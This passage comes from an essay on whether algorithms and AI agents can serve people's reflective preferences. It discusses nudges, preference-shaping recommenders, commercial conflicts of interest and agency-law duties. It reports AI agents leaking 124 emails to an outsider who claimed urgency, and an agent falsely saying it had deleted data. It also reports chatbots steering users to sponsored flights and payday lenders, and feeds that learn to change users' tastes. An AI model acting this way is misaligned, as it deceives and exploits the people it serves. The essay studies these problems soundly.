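In the third kind of case, the nudge creates the preference it is supposed to satisfy. For example, Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap Bronze health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. If she had started out in an expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred Gold. Either default makes her better off as judged by herself, so Sunstein concedes that this standard does not give a unique answer. It still rules out any plan she would dislike. To choose among the rest, he suggests inquiring directly into people's welfare or finding out what informed people usually pick when they choose actively.

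Ruth is much like Mary, because she values the wider plan more whenever she already has it. Neither of Sunstein's suggestions identifies a preference of her own. Judging which plan is better for her welfare requires some standard for weighing money against hospitals, and her own judgement was supposed to provide that standard. If most informed accountants choose the wider plan, it may be a sensible default for accountants, but Ruth could reasonably differ from them.

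Sunstein also says that Sugden misunderstands the purpose of the standard. Sunstein and Thaler openly accept a mild form of paternalism, and they use people's own judgement to limit it, not to show that it is absent. That is a fair answer about paternalism, but anyone who says that the engine carried out Ruth's reflective preference still faces a difficulty, because in the third kind of case she may not have had one.

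McCord draws a political conclusion from this gap. In the Cosmos Institute essay he asks "who defines the ideal?", meaning the informed, unbiased chooser the engine is supposed to imitate. Somebody has to decide whether each of Ruth's inclinations is a bias or a preference, and whether each free evening she takes is a failure of self-control or a reasonable liking for the present. McCord thinks the engine necessarily decides this, and so sets the standard by which it corrects her. "Necessarily" is too strong, because the site could show Ruth both of her figures and let her decide which to stand by. But if the site picks $25 without telling her, she will see only a recommendation that saves her $480, and will have no reason to suspect that the site has made a choice for her.

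### Options that no fact ranks

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks how much an ideal AI could help a rational person. He assumes the AI is unbiased and draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist, so any limits he finds would remain even with better engineering. When people can in principle rank their options, he thinks AI makes choosing faster and more accurate. It finds options they would have missed, improves their estimates of what will happen, and asks questions that help them see what they value.

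He thinks AI can help less with what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. Most people assume that if two options are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. Chang adds a fourth possibility, that they are on a par. Such options are in the same neighbourhood of value, but they offer such different kinds of value that tossing a coin between them would be inappropriate. Parity and equality respond differently to small improvements. If accountancy and nursing were exactly equal for someone, an extra $300 a year in accountancy would make it the better choice, but if they were on a par, it might not.

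When options are on a par, Chang thinks people can either drift into one or commit to it. By committing, a person puts themselves behind a feature of one option and so creates a new reason to choose it. Villiger's example is someone deciding between medicine, which represents helping others, and philosophy, which represents the pursuit of truth. Talking to a chatbot might lead this person to realise they want to become someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. They might even adopt a reason from the chatbot's text, as long as they recognise it as a reason and endorse it. But asking the chatbot which career to choose and then obeying would not be a commitment in Chang's sense.

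Behaviour does not reveal parity either. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep playing tennis, just like someone who preferred it all along. An adviser that told Ruth she was an 82% match for nursing could therefore report a ranking that doesn't exist and hide from her that the question was hers to settle. Villiger suggests that designers build systems to flag possible parity, for example when options offer different kinds of value and neither is clearly better. He only sketches how this would work.

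Philosophers disagree about whether parity exists. Some think hard choices are hard only because we lack information, and others think they are hard because words like "better" are vague. If missing information is the whole problem, a sufficiently informed adviser could tell Ruth which career is better for her.

### Choices that change the chooser

Some information may be unavailable until after the choice. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it may also change what they value. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People who have never had a child do not know how much they would value having one, so they cannot calculate the expected value of the choice. Parenthood may also change the values they would have used in the calculation.

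Nursing could be transformative for Ruth in both ways. She does not know what it is like to wash a dying man, and after a few years of nursing she may care less about her salary or about strangers. Villiger gives several reasons why asking an AI system with records of thousands of people who made the same change would not tell her which choice is rational.

Part of the trouble is measuring how much people value outcomes. Decision theorists represent this with a number called utility. Like a temperature, a utility means little until we know its scale, and converting between two temperature scales requires two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Nobody has found fixed points for converting one person's utilities into another's. Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from one to seven are easier to collect, but two equally satisfied nurses may answer six and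 four. Inferring values from career choices does not help either, because people who chose nursing did not yet know what it would be like.

Villiger also considers a personalised predictor, which bioethicists have proposed for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. It would learn from a patient's emails and posts as well as from data on similar patients. He argues that such a system faces a dilemma when a choice is transformative. Ruth has never been a nurse, so the predictor must either rely on how other people came to value nursing or use only her own record, which contains nothing about her valuing it. An AI simulation of Ruth as a nurse would have the same problem, and Villiger sees no reason to expect more from it than from talking to a real nurse who used to be an accountant.

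This is probably too strict a standard for a prediction. If nine in ten former accountants with Ruth's habits and family circumstances were glad they had retrained, she would be foolish to ignore that merely because they were judging by their own values. She can also get some of the missing experience by working a few weekend shifts as a care assistant.

Villiger's last argument is harder to answer. Suppose the adviser knew that Ruth now cares more about free evenings than about being useful to patients, and could predict perfectly that three years on a ward would reverse those priorities. Accountancy would be the better choice by her present values and nursing by her later ones, and even a perfect prediction would not determine how much weight to give each. This resembles the conflict between Sunday's Ruth and Tuesday's, except that the later Ruth would be neither tired nor tempted, and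 might stand by her new values for the rest of her life.

### When the system shapes the preference

So far the change in Ruth's values has come from the work, but it could also come from the system that is supposed to serve her. A film service can improve its predictions by learning what viewers like or by getting them to like what it predicted. Villiger takes this point from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. Psychologists have found that people tend to grow fonder of things they encounter repeatedly, so a viewer who keeps accepting mediocre recommendations may come to enjoy them. The service's accuracy would then rise even though it had learned nothing about what the viewer originally wanted.

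Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem formally. Engineers usually train a system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores each of its actions, and they assume that the rule stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on a further variable, θ (theta), which stands for the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same action may score well under one θ and badly under another. A system that adds up how the person rates each action at the time maximises

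*R*<sub>θ₀</sub>(*a*₀) + *R*<sub>θ₁</sub>(*a*₁) + …,

where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* and θₜ is the person's state at that step (the full version also includes the state of the world).

A two-evening example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. On Monday, Ruth would rate an evening of watching anatomy lessons at 3 and an evening of watching quarrels at −2. If she watches quarrels on Monday, she develops a taste for them and would rate a second evening of them on Tuesday at 10. If she watches anatomy lessons on Monday, her tastes stay the same.

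| What the feed shows | Total by her feelings each evening | Total by her Monday standard | Total by the standard she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy on both evenings | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quarrels on both evenings | 8 | −4 | 20 |

A feed that maximises the first total will show her quarrels, because a loss of 2 on Monday leads to a gain of 10 on Tuesday. It can learn to change her tastes without being programmed to, because changing them raises the total. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long period come close to this objective. They compare the last column to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward a chatbot for winning the rater over by flattery. On Tuesday night Ruth would sincerely say that the feed suited her, but her satisfaction would prove little, because the feed had helped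 to produce the standard by which she judged it. Sunstein has a similar worry about approval after the fact, and recalls the last lines of *1984*, in which the hero has come to love Big Brother.

Using Monday's standard throughout would avoid the problem in this example, but Carroll and colleagues show that it fails in others. In one of their cases, exposure turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system first learns Bob's preferences after that has happened, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back in if he starts to recover. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he hates the life once he is a poet. A careers adviser that held Ruth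 to what she wrote in October could do the same to her.

Making the system more short-sighted doesn't reliably help. It removes the incentive to change people slowly, but it also keeps the system from accounting for long-term harms, such as the loss of trust in a site that shows clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. This often rules out every policy except doing nothing.

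The numbers in the table cannot show whether the influence was wrong. If we replace the quarrels with chamber music, which Ruth finds dull on Monday and loves by Tuesday, the same figures describe her successfully learning to appreciate music. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story can make the influence in Bob's case look desirable. Somebody has to judge which influences are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone has a single "true" reward function that would settle the question. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but do not measure how often real systems change people in this way. The researchers remain cautiously hopeful because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

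### Constructive Alignment

If systems will change what people want in any case, designers could try to govern the change, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, all of which change over time, and that people construct preferences partly through the tools they use. On their view, designers should consider how a person's preferences develop as well as whether the system satisfies them at any one point.

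They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may cause between a person's urges, goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much regret how things went.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may shift the person's preferences.
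- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Bounded influence is the most direct response to drift. At each step, designers would estimate how far the person's expected preferences with the system differ from those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They would cap both the difference at each step and the total over time. Ruth's feed could then introduce her to something new, but it could not give her a strong taste for quarrels in one evening.

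The feed shows why the constraints have to be used together. Reflective endorsement tests the result against the standard a person ends up with, so two evenings of quarrels would easily pass. The feed could also satisfy inner coherence by wearing down Ruth's objection to the quarrels until none of her preferences conflicted. Only a cap on influence would catch either problem. But the cap depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies. For an educational system, they suggest comparison with a human tutor, who may change a pupil a good deal. They also admit that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

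Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how large the caps should be, and how a system would estimate preferences it cannot observe. Whoever makes these decisions will set a standard, so McCord's question applies again. Kanwal and Tran's fifth constraint is the easiest to apply to Ruth's career, because it does not require the adviser to know what she wants. The adviser could suggest an evening course or unpaid leave before suggesting that she resign.

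### Reflection as something people do

Defenders of delegation can drop the idea of a hidden preference and still appeal to reflective preferences. On this view, a reflective preference is what a person reaches by thinking a choice through properly, and it may not exist before then. It can still be the person's own, just as a jury's verdict is genuine although it did not exist before the jurors deliberated. Dworkin's account of autonomy and Schrage's charter similarly depend on procedure.

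Infante and colleagues discuss a good example, although they draw a different lesson from it. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate the theory of rational choice that Savage had defended. He redescribed both choices as lotteries with a hundred tickets and saw that, within each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took. On the other eleven, both choices were between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he changed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error.

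Infante and colleagues object only to the claim that Savage's reasoning had to lead to the uniquely correct answer, since someone who started elsewhere might have changed the first preference instead. Defenders can accept this, because Savage still ended with preferences he understood and was willing to live with, and he had worked them out himself. An adviser could help Ruth do the same by describing her choice between hospitals and money in several ways and letting her see where her answers conflict.

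Critics and defenders of purification also disagree about whether it needs an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had attacked the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of the method. After he replied, they acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. More recently, *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, as opposed to how the person reasons. Coherence can then serve as a standard for judging people's preferences from outside, without assuming a rational agent hidden inside them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it is less help in choosing between Ruth's two valuations, because she could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either one.

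Defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that many choices have a clear enough answer. Infante and colleagues say so themselves about household energy, where competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs. We don't need a theory of the self to conclude that a customer who pays more for the same electricity has made a mistake. Many of Ruth's sixty insurance plans probably cost more than another plan and cover no more.

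The same idea extends to harder cases. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest ranking one option above another only when a person would choose it however the options were presented. If the wider choice of hospitals cost $15 a month, Ruth would buy it on either of her valuations, $25 or $60, and if it cost $80 she would refuse it on either. The engines' recommendations differ only when the price is between $25 and $60, and at $40 the site could hand the decision back to her with an explanation. Infante and colleagues find the rule rather unhelpful because it leaves so much unranked. That is a serious drawback for a government planner who must choose one policy for millions of people, but less so for a website that can ask its user a question.

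Very little about Ruth's career would pass such a test. If reflection is treated as a procedure, its results have only as much authority as the procedure does. If the adviser chooses which former nurses she hears from, which questions she answers and in what order, it can influence a preference she will later regard as her own conclusion. Someone with a settled preference might notice a recommendation that went against it, but Ruth is still making up her mind and would have less to compare the recommendation with.

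## The objection that the algorithm serves whoever built it

Suppose nursing schools pay the maker of Ruth's careers adviser $2,000 for every student who enrols. The adviser tells her nothing false. It introduces her to three former accountants who love nursing, asks what she dislikes about invoices, and mentions night shifts last. A disinterested friend might have done any of these things. But the maker profits if Ruth chooses nursing, and she doesn't know that.

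An adviser with divided interests can make Ruth less independent even when each recommendation looks helpful, because she cannot tell which ones would have been different if nobody had paid. This would be a problem even if she had a settled preference and plenty of practice at choosing.

In the earlier insurance example, delegating to the comparison site cost Ruth $270, against $550 for choosing alone. Suppose the site now favours insurers that pay it commission, and one year in three this leaves her with a plan that costs $900 more. That adds $300 to her expected error, so delegating costs $570 and she would do better choosing alone. She probably wouldn't find out, since she still saves more than four hours every autumn and never sees the plan she missed.

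If commissions added only $100, she would still be $180 better off delegating. Many people would accept that bargain. Whether anything is wrong with it depends on whether the objection is about losing money or losing control.

### Hypernudging and consent

In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) explains why software can give a designer more control than an ordinary nudge does. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which forces a driver to do anything. The hump slows ambulances as well as speeding cars, whereas Google Maps tracks the individual car and the traffic. If the driver ignores a direction, Google Maps works out a new one from her current position.

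A hypernudge also responds to trends in the whole population and sends data about users back to the designer, who can use those data for other purposes. A change to Facebook's ranking can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

Sunstein uses satellite navigation as a model of guidance that respects people's ends. But the company that builds the system decides what counts as a good route, and a driver in an unfamiliar town would have trouble noticing if it changed that standard.

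Yeung thinks that users' consent, which a company might cite in its defence, means little. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. A notice detailed enough to inform people would overwhelm them, and a short one would leave out what they need to know. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether the emotions they were exposed to would change what they posted. It said they had consented by accepting its terms of service, but Yeung argues they could not reasonably have expected such an experiment.

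Yeung also distinguishes consent to the use of one's data from consent to deception. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food prominently because many customers want help choosing it. She accepts that the sign might deal with the deception, especially if customers can eat elsewhere, but she expects the nudge to work less well once people know about it. Ruth, by contrast, asked for her filter on Sunday, knows what it hides, and can still benefit from it. Yeung's argument therefore applies mainly to steering that people did not ask for.

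### Being in someone else's power

A company that never steered Ruth badly might still make her less free, according to what political philosophers call republicanism. The name refers to the Roman republic, not to any modern party. Republicans such as Philip Pettit think people are free when nobody dominates them, meaning nobody can interfere in their choices at will. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. If freedom only meant that nobody interfered, the slave would be free as long as the master stayed kind. Republicans think he is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any moment and the slave has to live with that possibility.

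Suppose Ruth's careers adviser takes no commission and gives her excellent advice for years. Its owner could still sell the company, or change how the adviser ranks careers without telling her. If only the owner's goodwill prevents this and she has come to rely on the adviser, a republican political theorist would say that she is already partly in the owner's power.

The comparison with slavery is far from exact, because Ruth can close the app. But her position gets worse as leaving gets harder, for example if the adviser holds ten years of records that she can't take elsewhere. It would also get worse if, as McCord predicts, long reliance weakened her ability to tell when she should leave.

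Republicans can accept some kinds of dependence. Patients depend on surgeons, but surgeons answer to courts and licensing bodies, so they can't use their power over patients at will. Ruth could likewise escape domination without making every choice herself if she or somebody acting for her had enough control over the company.

### Influence without a manipulator

Critics often describe commercial steering as manipulation. Graff (2025) thinks in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that this description makes the complaint harder to prove. On the standard accounts, manipulation requires an intention or attitude, and it is unclear who would have it. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, each employee may truthfully deny having intended the effect, and attributing intentions to an algorithm is even more controversial.

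Graff imagines a woman who spends an evening scrolling through photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. She then sees an advertisement for a ticket seller and buys two tickets to see a band she vaguely likes. Nobody planned this, but the company running the site had trained a model to maximise time on the site and clicks on advertisements, and the model learned that people like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing party photographs. Graff compares the company to a housing firm whose neglected building collapses on its tenants. The firm is to blame for exposing them to a risk it could have avoided, whatever it intended.

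In Graff's account, autonomous people must be able to act for good reasons that fit their longer-term commitments. The woman in the story had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A label saying the site had noticed her interest in livelier evenings might help her judge whether going out was a good idea. But the feed could still play on her insecurity whenever she logged in. One concert would hardly matter, but after a year of such evenings she might doubt that she was ever the kind of person who cared about languages.

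Graff offers these examples as illustrations, not as evidence of how often such things happen, and he notes that research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive. His argument does show that a company's good intentions are not enough to protect its users. The danger comes from training a system on the company's measure of success when that measure leaves out the user's commitments. A feed trained on a good measure of those commitments would not carry the same risk.

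### What an agent owes

People have long relied on lawyers, brokers and other human agents, who also face temptations. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, compare AI agents with the duties set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law on the subject. Under these duties, a human agent must:

- act solely for the principal, and make no secret profit from the position;
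- keep the principal's information confidential, and not use it for other purposes without permission;
- tell the principal about facts that the principal would want to know;
- take the care expected of a competent agent, and follow lawful instructions.

A human broker who took a secret commission to steer Ruth towards a worse plan would breach the duties of loyalty and candour. An agent who breaches these duties may have to compensate the principal and give up the profit.

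Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot yet meet these standards. Loyalty assumes one agent and one principal, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who wrote its standing instructions, and the user, who usually cannot see those instructions. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight. The agent may serve the traveller well, but it acts for the airline, and the traveller is at best the other party to the deal.

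Outsiders can also exploit an AI agent, because it cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text written by other people. Cheong and colleagues describe a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. Agents can also misreport what they have done. One told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory when they were still in the current session.

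Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but competence alone would not make them loyal, since a more capable model could also be better at promoting its provider's partners. However, *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that a system loyal only to its user might carry out illegal or harmful orders. This is a reason to limit loyalty rather than abandon it, since human agents do not have to obey unlawful instructions either. For example, the comparison site can refuse to help Ruth commit fraud without selling her a worse plan.

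Software has no money or reputation to lose, so liability cannot deter it as it deters a human agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, therefore proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. Its main example is Amazon's shopping agent, which draws on a customer's full shopping history and can buy from other websites without the customer leaving the Amazon app. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether Amazon's advertising relationships affect the recommendations. The brief does not show that they do, but customers cannot tell.

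An agent that combines records from several services can also infer things its user never disclosed, such as illness or financial distress. Ruth's comparison site needs to know her prescriptions to choose a good plan, but the same information could help someone else decide what to sell her.

### Sponsors, sellers and weaker agents

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whose interests AI models favour when a company's interests conflict with a customer's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, they asked 23 language models to recommend flights on behalf of a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or a comparable one for little more than half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83%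 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Newer models have replaced these, so the rates may not describe what people use now. But the models were responding to similar instructions, so the range in their rates shows that how they were built made a large difference to how often they put the company ahead of the customer.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, with 100 trials each. Ten were open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the alternative cost $500 to $700. The researchers also tried adding a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

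| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The baseline for the open-weight models ranged from 47% to 71% depending on which AI grader judged the same answers, but the effect of the requests appeared with all three. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for a table. However, their most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone worked nearly as well. With or without the table, users could undo most of the steering with one sentence. An instruction from the company to consider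 only the customer's interests did less, reducing GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

The most reliable requests gave the model a standard. Ruth could tell the comparison site to pick the cheapest plan that covers her doctor and her prescriptions. She has no similar rule to give the careers adviser, because she is still working out what would make nursing the better choice.

Maier and colleagues also varied the commission and the customer's wealth in tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model may have been adjusting for what customers could afford, but the two flights had comparable schedules, so wealthier customers paid more for little benefit. Personal details that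 people supply to get better advice can in this way cost them money.

In another test, the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned such a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. People in financial distress are unlikely to shop around or to know which request would protect them.

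Unlike these tests, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) involved human buyers. Participants chose a real e-book to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, while others talked to a chatbot, which in some conditions actively promoted those titles. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that across the study's two experiments, with 2,012 participants, active persuasion led people to choose sponsored books substantially more often than the search page did. But when participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, the persuaded group was not significantly less likely to keep it.

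The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so there was no reason to expect them to be worse. And choosing between a book and a dollar is a crude test of how much someone values the book. Still, the result suggests that a company can strongly influence what people choose without making them measurably worse off. Someone who cares only about welfare may see little wrong with this, but a republican would object that the company had gained power over what people read.

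Sellers can also steer an agent that has no sponsor. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reviews evidence that prices, ratings, the order of products and the wording of a page affect what AI shoppers choose. In some of this research, sellers wrote page content that made search assistants promote their products and discredit competing products. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

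A user can also lose out because the other side has a better agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* counts 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The company also ran other versions of the market for research, without telling the participants. Two of them randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*.

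People with Opus closed about two more deals on average, and Opus got $3.64 more for identical items, a sizeable difference when the average deal was worth about $22. The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the figures may not apply to house sales or salaries. But the experiment shows that a loyal agent can still leave its user worse off than someone with a better one.

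### Different owners

Danaher replies that outside influence has always existed. If Ruth chose her insurance alone, insurers would still advertise to her, and the names she recognised would partly reflect their marketing budgets. The degree of influence can still matter, though. In the e-book experiments, both the search page and the chatbot favoured sponsored titles, but active persuasion by the chatbot had a much larger effect.

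Sunstein accepts that self-interested designers could exploit the biases that choice engines are supposed to correct, and he looks to regulation to restrain them. The Stanford brief proposes four obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and they would be barred from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. They would need informed consent to reuse data from a task for any other purpose, and users' approval before an agent took certain high-stakes actions. These duties would apply only when an agent acts with delegated authority, starting with fields such as health care and finance.

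Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough, because people need time, skill and alternatives to use it, and may never see the options the agent rejected. Lawsuits would not be enough either, since people rarely notice these breaches and usually lose little from each one. Ruth would be unlikely to sue over $300 she did not know she had lost. A regulator could discover more by sending the site thousands of invented customers and checking whether its recommendations followed the commissions, much as Wu and colleagues did with flights.

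Users could also pay for their agents themselves. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI tested advertisements on its free and cheapest paid plans but not on its other paid plans, and Anthropic said that Claude would remain ad-free. Payment removes one conflict of interest but can create others. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models the market mathematically, points out that improving an ad-supported plan may reduce what other customers will pay to avoid advertisements. A company that sells both kinds of plan therefore has a reason not to improve the ad-supported one. In the model, some users who see advertisements are better off than they would be in a market with only subscriptions, but users of ad-free plans are worse off. The Anthropic experiment also suggests that if better agents cost more, people who cannot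 afford them will get worse deals.

Ruth could go further and run an agent herself, with no company to give it hidden instructions. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) offers some support for this idea. When language models chose among sellers of the same product on Amazon, they gave more weight to price and ratings, whereas Amazon's own selection algorithm strongly favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, so it responded to its user's standard but did not always meet it. Running her own agent also would not protect Ruth from sellers who write their pages to influence it.

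The republican worry mainly concerns whether people can control an agent and leave it. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue that people should be able to see what authority they have delegated, trace an agent's actions to whoever authorised them, and withdraw that authority. They also want agents from different companies to work together, so people do not get locked into one. If Ruth could move her records to a rival adviser in an afternoon, her present adviser's owner would have less power over her.

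Most of the objection is therefore to the present owners of these systems and the terms they offer, not to delegation itself. A commission harms Ruth because the site works partly for insurers, and that could change while she continued to delegate. Graff objects to what companies train their feeds to maximise, and Yeung objects mostly to steering that people have not knowingly accepted. But even an agent that Ruth owned could be weaker than the other party's agent or fall for a seller's tricks, and she would need some way to notice. She can compare its choice of insurance with last year's bills, but she would have to judge its advice about nursing before she knew what the work was like. Even an honest adviser could therefore have a good deal of power over her.

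## Evidence on whether algorithms can find and follow reflective preferences

Suppose the company behind Ruth's video app takes no commission and wants to show her what she would choose on reflection. It still has to infer this mostly from her behaviour, such as how long she watched each clip. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) gave two possible reasons why people say one thing and do another. They may misunderstand their own desires, in which case a system does well to go by what they do. Or they may be unhappy with what they do and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on their behaviour will reinforce it. The paper noted that Netflix's key measure, whether people watched films, could not distinguish a viewer who valued the service from one who was addicted to it.

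### Why longer sessions can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a well-meaning company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model resembles Shefrin and Thaler's doer and planner. The user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a considering side, system 2. Each clip has a probability *p* of hooking system 1, and when it does, the user goes straight on to the next clip without deciding to. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each clip until it has had enough, and after each clip there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each clip also costs *W*, the value of whatever the user could have been doing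 instead. If the user opens the app at all, the expected results are:

- clips watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net value to system 2 = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the clips that fit the user's system 2 preferences, and the second covers those the user watches after these preferences favor stopping.

Suppose for Ruth *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so she wants ten clips on an average evening and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes its clips harder to stop watching. Their quality stays the same in the third column and rises in the last, where *v* is 2 + *p*.

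| Chance that a clip hooks her | Clips watched | Net value, same quality | Net value, rising quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 10 |

Ruth watches the same number of clips in both cases, so the company cannot tell from the length of her sessions whether it is helping her. If quality stays the same, the longest session it can get from her is twenty clips, and she gains nothing from it. If the company makes the clips any harder to resist, she is better off never opening the app, and her use drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit. If quality rises as the clips become harder to resist, Ruth does best when about 68% of them hook her and she watches twelve. A company that maximised her watching would raise that share to about 95%, where she watches almost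 thirty and again gains nothing.

The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, which needs an argument, as the example of the man who wanted fish at three in the afternoon showed. It also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts how long system 1 will keep the person on the platform, whereas Allcott and colleagues found that people underestimate their future use. But under these assumptions, it proves that a platform can fail to serve its users' preferences even when it is trying to. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a helpful outsider, such as the maker of a browser extension that re-ranks a feed according to the user's activity, would have the same problem. Both would need evidence besides the user's activity, and most researchers have obtained it by asking people.

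### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large experiment on whether a recommender could learn what people would ideally want to read. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked them to rate how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from each person's responses to the other 42, including whether the person would save an article for later.

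In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the 42 posts, and each was recommended either the article the models predicted they would actually want most, the one the models predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions led to different articles. The last three rows of the table show averages on a seven-point scale.

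| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People who received ideal recommendations were also willing to pay about a fifth more per month for the service, and were more inclined to think that the company cared about their interests. The experiment shows that a system can infer people's ideals from their behaviour, and not only what they feel drawn to, if it is trained on people's answers about those ideals. A video company could similarly ask a few thousand users about their ideal evening and use the answers to predict what other users would ideally watch.

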